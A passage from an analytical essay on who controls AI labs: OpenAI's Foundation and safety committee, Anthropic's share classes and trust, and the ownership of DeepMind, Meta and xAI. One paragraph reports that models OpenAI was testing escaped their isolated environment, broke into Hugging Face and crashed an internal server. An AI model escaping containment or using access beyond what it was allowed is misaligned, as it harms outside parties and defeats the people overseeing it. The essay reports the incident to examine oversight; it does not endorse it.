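Investors who cannot vote for a board can still refuse to buy the shares, and a company that needs money as often as OpenAI does must consider their views. Fried expects this pressure to affect the governance terms eventually. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure prevented a listing at a reasonable price. There is no evidence yet that the structure caused the weak demand.

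### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but mostly the same people sit on both boards. The Foundation had eight directors at the restructuring, and all except Kolter also joined the company's board, including Altman, who is still the company's chief executive. Two banking chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers.

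OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and the argument has some merit. A director who attends the company's meetings knows far more about its plans than one who reads a summary afterwards. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that knowledge turns a right to decide into real control. But directors who approve a risky project for the company then have to review their own judgment when they meet as the Foundation. Altman also has a vote on who supervises him. Means's comparison with popes and cardinals fits the Foundation better than it fitted the Pennsylvania Railroad, whose shareholders could have voted the management out.

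To reduce the overlap slightly, the California agreement required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet designated anyone. On 9 September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He may be the second director if he stays off the company's board, but the agreement calls for a "current" director, which on a strict reading means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

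With Christiano, the committee also gains another member who can judge technical claims himself. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But the Foundation's directors gave him his seat, and his expertise doesn't entitle him to keep it.

The committee can use its veto only if it knows what the company is doing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, after the models had crashed an internal server, and took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. Not For Private Gain, which collected these details from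 OpenAI's reports and the press, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It also found no sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff.

Not For Private Gain lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission when making decisions about safety. The incident is weak evidence of noncompliance, since people who care only about safety can still misjudge a warning. It is better evidence that the committee depends on the staff it oversees for information. If the staff see no reason to stop a test, the committee may never learn that there was a decision to make.

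### Guardians who do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter call the Foundation's directors self-appointed mission guardians. Legal scholars have usually worried that guardians will do too little to defend the mission, because they gain nothing personally by defending it and the company needs money from investors, help from commercial partners and the goodwill of its founders. Employees who own shares also want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. Because investors cannot dismiss them, guardians can make a decision that ruins the investors and still fails to achieve what the guardians wanted.

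Their precedent is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream company known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled disagreements privately for about two decades. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever holdings. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had intended.

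Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The directors' decision can explain only part of that, because the period includes Unilever's unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022. The damage to the mission is also smaller than Fried and Reiter suggest. If the directors had done nothing, Ben & Jerry's would have gone on selling in Israel anyway, under a licence that came up for renewal. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the study.)

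Later events favour the view that owners have the final say. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent company imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent company's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, and Fried and Reiter stress that everyone had treated them as irremovable for more than four years. OpenAI's investors could not remove directors this way, because the company needs the Foundation's approval to change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly disadvantages the Class N shares.

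Fried and Reiter's second example is OpenAI in 2023, where the directors who dismissed Altman soon had to take him back, and all but one of them left the board. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to prevent a repeat. They note that only three firms have ever had guardians of this kind, the third being Anthropic. Two failures out of three are a reason for caution, but three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such boards fail. Fried also concedes that OpenAI's present directors are unlikely to do anything drastic.

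Evidence since 2025 gives more support to the concern that guardians do too little. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation also owes its wealth to the company it supervises. A tax filing valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $26.8 billion of that was rights to additional shares. OpenAI describes a warrant that pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The directors do not personally receive this money, but any they give up for safety comes partly out of what their charity could spend on its other work.

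Both worries could apply to the same board. A part-time board that is told little will usually not intervene. If it then discovers something alarming, it has had no chance to make small corrections earlier, and halting a release or dismissing the chief executive may look like its only options.

### Who can enforce the mission

The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, but members of the public generally cannot sue a charity's directors, so the attorneys general do that on their behalf. California's agreement entitles its attorney general to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The agreement does not include a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a judge. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may be less interested in OpenAI.

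Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises in court. He had left the board in 2018, and in 2024 he sued Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, for breaking what he said was a founding agreement. He dropped that case and filed a similar one two months later. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, Gioino reports. Other founders or donors might still be able to enforce a charity's mission, since Musk's case reached a jury. But he had far more money for lawyers than most donors and a rival AI company that stood to gain, and the Foundation's directors still kept their powers. Kolter's and Taylor's testimony at the trial is some of the best public evidence of how the Foundation works.

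Shareholders can sue over the directors' balancing duty only if they together hold at least 2% of the stock. At a valuation of $852 billion, that stake is worth about $17 billion, which limits such suits to the largest investors or a very large coalition. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, the threshold will drop to $2 million in stock, and a single researcher who holds that much could sue.

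## How Anthropic divides votes among founders, trustees, staff and investors

Anthropic divides the power to choose its board between two small groups, whereas a single charity appoints OpenAI's whole board. A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a company owned by seven of its co-founders controls the vote for the other three. The other shareholders together own about nine-tenths of the stock but can decide a vote only when the founders fail to agree.

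This structure is already in force. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale closed the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Investors paid about $119.5 billion across the public sale and a private sale to seven technology companies, and roughly $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders.

### Five classes of shares

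The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Two of them consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
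| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote decides matters put to shareholders as a whole, such as a merger, and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class T share carries no vote in these decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the general vote and the Class T share's power together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

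An investor who bought 30% of the Class A shares would get 30% of 49.9%, or about 15%, of the general vote. Those shares would be nearly a fifth of the company, worth almost $300 billion at the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation that *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) takes from the press. Class A makes up at most about 65% of Anthropic's stock, because Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*) are Class N, as is the 6.5% held by Anthropic's own charitable fund (Vonk, 2026).

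The fund has no say over the trust's four seats and cannot win the other three. Even if every other Class A holder voted with it, the founders would still outvote them by 50.1% to 49.9%. The prospectus warns buyers that they generally cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

They keep a few legal rights. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would make that class worse off. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, anyone with $2 million of its stock, about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, can also sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. That right comes from owning stock, so Amazon and Google have it too. The right is weak, given how far the statute protected MPower's directors.

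A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Buyers of Amazon's shares could therefore get votes that Amazon never had. This would spread the 49.9% over more shares without changing the founders' majority.

### The founders' company

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four members can cast 50.1% of the general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Five of the seven made their careers in technical research. Clark was a journalist before he worked on AI policy, and Daniela Amodei's background is in management. The five researchers could therefore form a majority even if one of them sided with the other two.

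Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, as the prospectus acknowledges. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the press it was still fair to call him one. But he is not a member of Founder LLC and has no part in its vote. He presumably votes with the staff, since the filing counts only seven co-founders.

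The founders can keep this power while owning very little stock. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion each. A valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the seven together own about 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them with about 2% in total. They would still cast 50.1% of the general vote, because new stock cannot dilute the Class F share. The other shareholders have already consented to this arrangement, so the founders don't need a pyramid of holding companies like the one the Van Sweringen brothers used to control their railways with about 1% of the assets.

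In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis discusses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the sort of takeover that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation should prevent. Gadinis argues that Musk's price was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to refuse such an offer. If they accepted, four founders could still vote down the sale, however much the other shareholders stood to gain.

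The founders can lose this power in two ways. The first is by failing to reach a majority on how to vote, in which case the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Seven people who all vote yes or no always produce a majority, so a deadlock requires an abstention or a departure. Suppose one founder has left, and three of the remaining six want to accept a merger and three don't. If 70% of the Class A votes favour the merger, 70% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes. The fund with 30% of Class A would then have 30% of the total vote instead of 15%. This rule helps whichever founders agree with the outside investors, since they can get their way by refusing to compromise.

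The other way is attrition, because the Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, departures concentrate control further, since two founders are a majority if only three remain. After the share lapses, ordinary shareholders decide the general vote.

Even then, investors would not control the board, and they would gain less from the founders' departure than the trust would. Anthropic's directors would divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Many American companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer must win several annual elections. A buyer who won every election at Anthropic would still have only three of the seven seats, because the Class T share has no expiry date.

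### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually most of them. One of the first five trustees was Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since February 2026, Anthropic's charter has given the trust four of the seven board seats.

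The trust has five seats, and four trustees were serving when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, in October. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote.

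Like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, the trustees choose their own successors. But the trustees are a separate body from Anthropic's board, while most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's company. The trust owns nothing that rises in value with Anthropic, so its trustees do not have to weigh safety against a charitable budget, as the Foundation's directors do. They also have no financial reason to defend the mission.

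The trust's clearest effect so far is on who sits on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists three directors the trust had elected by October 2026: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, whom the post identifies by a process of elimination. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so all its members are directors the trust elected.

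Jay Kreps held the fourth seat until he resigned in May 2026. It was still empty on 7 October, so the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trust was entitled to a majority during those months and could have had one by appointing somebody. The delay makes it harder to believe that the trustees saw themselves as guarding against the founders.

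Even when all seven board seats are filled, the trust may have less control than it seems to. Zinner notes that one of its four choices needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

### From the trustees to the researchers

If the trustees think Anthropic is releasing models before testing them properly, they cannot order a delay. The filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out, so they can only advise the company or change the directors they elected.

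If those directors agree with the trustees, they can tell Dario Amodei to hold back the next model and dismiss him if he refuses. Dismissing him takes four of the seven votes, so if the three directors elected by the founders back him, all four of the trust's directors have to vote against him. Even if he is dismissed, he could keep his seat on the board, because Founder LLC can go on electing him. The new chief executive would then need research leaders to help carry out the delay, and some of them are founders with a share in the Class F vote.

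A cautious researcher is at the other end of the same chain. She takes her worry about a model to her manager, who may or may not pass it on to the executives, and the executives decide what the directors hear. The trustees are one step further away. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have formal authority over the directors, who have formal authority themselves, but the trustees probably have very little of the information they would need for real authority.

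Anthropic's trustees have a right to some information. Under the charter that loops examined, the company had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trust's directors could then try to stop those actions. This requirement covers large transactions better than ordinary decisions, such as when to release a product.

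One founder also learns of new trustees before they are appointed. Nasdaq usually requires a committee of independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder who runs the company day to day, on its nominating and governance committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee. She can therefore object to someone who may soon be choosing her supervisors, though the notice requirement does not give her a veto.

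### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and built in a failsafe, which critics called a kill switch. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Press reports put the required majority at 85%.

The danger to the trust depended on whose shares counted. At a threshold of 85%, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes can protect the trust. The founders held 9% at the public offering, so they would need help from staff or other friendly holders to reach that level, and much more help after giving away most of their stock. One worry was that an activist investor could assemble the supermajority, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell its shares once the price had risen. Amazon and Google would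 have needed nearly everyone else to agree to such a plan, although their stakes made it look easier. With 28% between them, they could equally have blocked it if their shares had counted.

In the charter that applied before the offering, loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed its special stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the trust agreed. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October, so the public could not check its terms. A second unpublished document, a voting agreement, may also have limited whom the trust could appoint.

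The public offering shifted the power to overrule the trust toward the people it supervises. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, which is consistent with it settling disputes between founders and trustees.

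This kind of override is much easier to use than one that needs 85% of the stockholders, because seven founders can easily confer and the voters they have to persuade are their employees. The staff might back the founders out of loyalty, or because a delay would lower the value of their shares. The trust is therefore a strong check on the founders only if they have lost their employees' confidence.

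Class E gives Anthropic's researchers a new kind of vote, which comes with the job and carries no financial stake. At OpenAI, researchers can vote on removing directors only if they own shares, and only in proportion to their holdings. If Anthropic's founders need the staff's support to overrule the trust, researchers who want a slower release could side with the trustees and win. They would first have to persuade their colleagues, because Anthropic issues Class E to employees generally, including salespeople.

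### Doubts about the trustees

Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects to who the trustees are. Fontaine runs a leading national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, so in Jacobin's view the security establishment gained a say in the company without having to buy it. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. The filing openly lists national security among the fields in which trustees should have expertise. A career in Washington is some reason to doubt that a trustee would resist the government, but it is little evidence of whether he would resist Dario Amodei.

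Mowshowitz has a better objection, which is that the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety, although the filing lists that field too. Christiano could have read a safety report and judged for himself whether the tests were adequate. His successors have to ask someone, and most of the people who know the answer work for the company. They could hire independent advisers, but the work would still be difficult for a part-time group.

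The mission's wording gives them little to hold the company to. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Until then, almost anything a successful AI company does can count as serving the long-term benefit of humanity. In a related complaint, Gadinis argues in his article *Berkeley Law professor* (2026) that the mission "needs machinery".

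Supporters can reply that nobody knows how to design such a body, so it would be reckless to create one that nobody can correct. This is a good answer to Fried and Reiter, who worry that investors cannot remove mission guardians. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its other contingency plans, which it says preserve flexibility if circumstances change. For example, if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

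A shareholder override protects the company against foolish trustees if many independent shareholders control it, but when the founders hold half of the override vote, it also protects them against sensible trustees. Anthropic could have required a long waiting period or the agreement of outsiders chosen for the purpose. Either would make it harder for the founders to override the trustees during a dispute.

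A decision that the trust had changed would be evidence of its influence over the founders. Its record of appointments isn't enough, because the founders may have been happy with every one of them. Anthropic's restraint isn't enough either. In a letter to investors, the founders say they want to stay free to move more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage. Vonk reports their example, a model they first held back from wide release because its cyber capabilities had gone too far. The founders claim the credit for that delay, so the trustees had nothing to overrule. A trustee's quiet advice could also have changed a plan without leaving any public trace. The trust's power will be proven only when its directors block something the founders want and the founders accept the decision.

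### Owners without votes and experts with them

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot vote for any of its directors, which is strong evidence against the view that investors control the labs through their shares. Microsoft can vote on removing directors at OpenAI, though this would achieve little.

Anthropic's founders are owners, so a defender of the critics' case could answer that owners still rule there. A founder with $20 billion of stock is certainly one of the few large shareholders to whom, in Sweezy's view, control had passed. But the size of the founders' holdings does not explain their control, since Amazon owns more stock than all seven of them combined. They control the general vote because the other shareholders let them have a special share, and the remaining question is why those shareholders agreed.

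One explanation is that the investors needed the founders more than the founders needed any particular investor. Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked its shareholders to approve the new class of supervoting shares. New investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic sold its shares at $83 after offering them at $70 to $78. Galbraith would have expected this, because the people who are hardest to replace gain power first and votes later.

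The trouble is that founders of quite ordinary technology companies get the same deal. Lichtenberg cites figures compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. An investor who knows this might give up her vote quite cheerfully, without any theory about scarce AI talent. (It doesn't follow that the founders' votes caused the better returns. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.)

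Anthropic therefore fits both accounts, and we can't tell which is right from its founders' victories over investors. Its other researchers are a better test because they have much of the same expertise but none of the Class F vote, and their bosses answer to a board that the founders and the trust elect between them. Even Mann, who has been at Anthropic since early 2021 and whom people call a co-founder, has no say over the Class F share.

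The investors' remaining leverage is that Anthropic may need more of their money. The offering has made that need less urgent, but the company has promised to spend far more on computing than it raised. Investors without a vote can still set terms for any new funding, and some had already written theirs into contracts.

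## Labs owned by a parent company or controlled by one founder

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI labs and the former xAI each belong to a larger listed company in which one or two founders hold most of the votes. No trustees or charity oversee these labs. Unlike at Anthropic, the people with the votes at Google, Meta and SpaceX are mostly not the people who train the models, so these companies are a better test of whether owners prevail over researchers.

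### The lab as a division

Owning a lab outright is the simplest way to control it. The parent company appoints the lab's head, sets its budget, and can merge it with another division or close it. It needs no contract for this because it holds all the residual rights. Some labs are legally separate companies with their own directors, as DeepMind was after Google bought it, but a parent that owns all the shares can replace those directors at any time.

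A parent company can promise its lab independence, but the lab will find it hard to enforce the promise because it would normally need approval to sue from its directors, whom the parent appoints. The promise is more reliable if the lab's founders signed the contract personally, or if the parent gave some of the votes to an outsider.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent, Alphabet, makes the decisions about DeepMind, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together replace the board that employs him. They hold Class B shares with ten votes each, which gave them about 52% of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2024.

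### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*. The founders could have stayed independent, but Google offered them computing power and a steady supply of cash.

They asked for unusual protection in return. 9to5Google, citing the magazine *1843*, describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that the two sides signed in the year before the sale. It barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The board's membership was secret, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

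On paper, this was a stronger right than the OpenAI Foundation's committee has, since the committee can only halt a release. But the right covered a technology that did not exist yet, and someone would have to decide when it had been built. Until then, Google had the ordinary powers of an owner, including control of DeepMind's budget. No public evidence shows that the ethics board ever overruled Google or that the contract is still in force.

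The founders evidently thought the contract was not enough, because they went on to ask for a new legal structure like a nonprofit's. They believed that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Google wanted products from its investment. The talks lasted at least two years, and by May 2021 Google had ended them without granting the new structure. Fudzilla's guess that Google wanted to keep control of the technology is reasonable, since Pichai had described AI as the key to Google's future and Alphabet had spent billions of dollars on it.

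Once they had sold their shares, the founders had little to bargain with except their own labour. They could have resigned, and some colleagues would probably have followed, but the code, the models and the computers would have stayed with Google. Hart and Moore describe this advantage of ownership.

### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Google wanted to speed up its work and stop dividing its researchers between two organisations. The merger ended any realistic hope of a separate DeepMind.

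Hassabis still gained a good deal from it, because Google chose him to run the combined lab. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, describes how he organised researchers into "strike teams", a method he had learned in the video game industry. He moved them onto shared code and gave them defined goals. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models ranked above OpenAI's on benchmarks. At first there was little sign of the damage that Grossman and Hart warn buyers about. Google got its product, and Hassabis had more researchers working for him than he ever had as head of an independent company.

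Demis Hassabis's authority still came from Google. In August 2026 he stopped running the lab day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis told the staff that the decision was his own and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture, which may well be true. But unlike the chairman of a company, the chairman of a division isn't elected by shareholders, so he has only the powers the parent gives him.

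Google's military work tests the promises made in 2014 more directly. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a LessWrong post, covers the resignation of Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons. The post argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen.

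If so, the condition did not bind Google for long. But Google may not have overruled Hassabis. When it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, he co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. He may have changed his mind, or accepted a decision he could not prevent. Turner's defeat is easier to interpret but unsurprising, since he was a researcher with no formal say over the contract.

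### Meta's votes and its research labs

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. His holdings in the April 2026 proxy statement, which the company sends to shareholders before a meeting, come to 3,418,879,127 votes, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Meta (2026) reported that the shares represented at its annual meeting in May carried 92.19% of all votes. Those shares had about 5.18 billion votes, so the total is about 5.62 billion, of which Zuckerberg holds 60.8%. Nearly all his votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so about 13% of the company's stock is enough to give him this majority.

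Other shareholders have asked for equal votes. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes a proposal to phase out the extra votes within seven years, or another period that the board could justify. A proposal on the two share classes failed at the May 2026 meeting, with 26.5% of the votes in favour. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least 78% of the other votes cast were in favour.

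Meta's directors are in a weak position to resist Mark Zuckerberg, who can replace all of them. Dina Powell McCormick, who used to supervise him as a director, now works for him in management and helps lead Meta's computing effort, according to his letter to shareholders in the proxy statement from Meta (2026).

For about a decade, Zuckerberg gave Meta's scientists a fair amount of freedom. In 2013 he hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to set up a research lab that became known as FAIR. LeCun and his colleagues largely chose their own topics and published a great deal. Then, in April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of language models that disappointed many developers.

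Within three months, Zuckerberg put the research under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and chose Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang, 28, had built Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Meta had just agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of that company. LeCun, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, now reported to Wang. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in the new organisation, including jobs at FAIR, but spared the small team building its next leading models. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company.

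LeCun and Zuckerberg disagreed mainly about what to build. LeCun had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that researchers should build systems that learn how the physical world works, for instance from video. Zuckerberg put most of Meta's money into language models. In an interview after he left, LeCun said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4, and that Wang lacked research experience. There is no public account of LeCun trying to block the reorganisation, so it is better evidence that Zuckerberg could change direction without his chief scientist's support than that he could overcome his chief scientist's resistance.

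It also fits the prediction that experts keep their discretion only while owners are satisfied. Nobody's legal rights changed in 2025. Zuckerberg had voting control throughout FAIR's years of freedom and used it when the results were bad. Competition from OpenAI and Google might have led him to concentrate on products even if Llama 4 had been mediocre rather than disappointing, but the decision would still have been his.

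Meta also poses a problem for Galbraith's expectation that specialists would gain power in a company that could finance itself. It earned $22.9 billion from its operations in the first quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), so it meets his condition better than any independent lab. The money freed Zuckerberg from outside investors, but he did not have to share that freedom with the company's specialists.

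Researchers could still earn a lot of money and high rank at Meta through their expertise after the change, but Zuckerberg decided whose expertise counted. Meta made enormous offers to recruit researchers for the new lab, and Zuckerberg named one of them, Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI. The lab released its first model in April 2026.

### xAI and SpaceX

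Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it for SpaceX stock in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the merger as a transaction between entities "under common control".

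The lab was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to use the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The merger matters more than the names, because it put the researchers into a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. They may move again, since SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) mentions a possible combination with Tesla, Musk's car company.

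Musk's voting power is larger than Zuckerberg's. In its June prospectus, SpaceX expected him to hold 82.4% of the votes after its public offering that month. The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* breaks down his holdings as of August. Those holdings and the number of shares outstanding on 15 October imply that he now has about 86% of the votes.

| Musk's shares | Number | Votes | Part of all SpaceX votes |
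|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, held in trusts | 0.85 billion | 0.85 billion | 1.4% |
| Class B, held in trusts | 3.92 billion | 39.2 billion | 63.6% |
| Restricted Class B | 1.30 billion | 13.0 billion | 21.1% |
| Total | 6.07 billion | 53.0 billion | 86.1% |

This calculation assumes that he has not bought or sold any shares since the August filing. The most likely reason for the increase is that other early shareholders have converted Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, into Class A shares, which carry one, to sell them.

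A fifth of SpaceX's votes come from stock that Musk has not yet fully earned. His restricted shares vest only if the company meets performance targets and other conditions, but he can vote them now, as Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* explains. He would still have a large majority of the votes without them.

Class B shareholders elect a majority of SpaceX's board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He holds about 98% of the class. Fund overseers pointed out in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Musk says he needs this control to concentrate on projects that take five to ten years. Other shareholders who object to his spending on AI can sell their shares, and the price fell in August after SpaceX reported its results, but they cannot make him spend less.

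All eleven people who founded xAI with Elon Musk have left. The last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, left in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Kroiss had led pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of data. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Musk had announced earlier that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

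Founders leave start-ups for many reasons, so the eleven departures don't mean that eleven people lost arguments with Musk. These founders also had stock in a company worth $250 billion, which makes it easier to stop working for a demanding boss. But their departures show that Musk's position never depended on the people who had built the lab with him. He kept reorganising it after they left. In November 2026, SpaceX laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

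### What researchers could get from their owners

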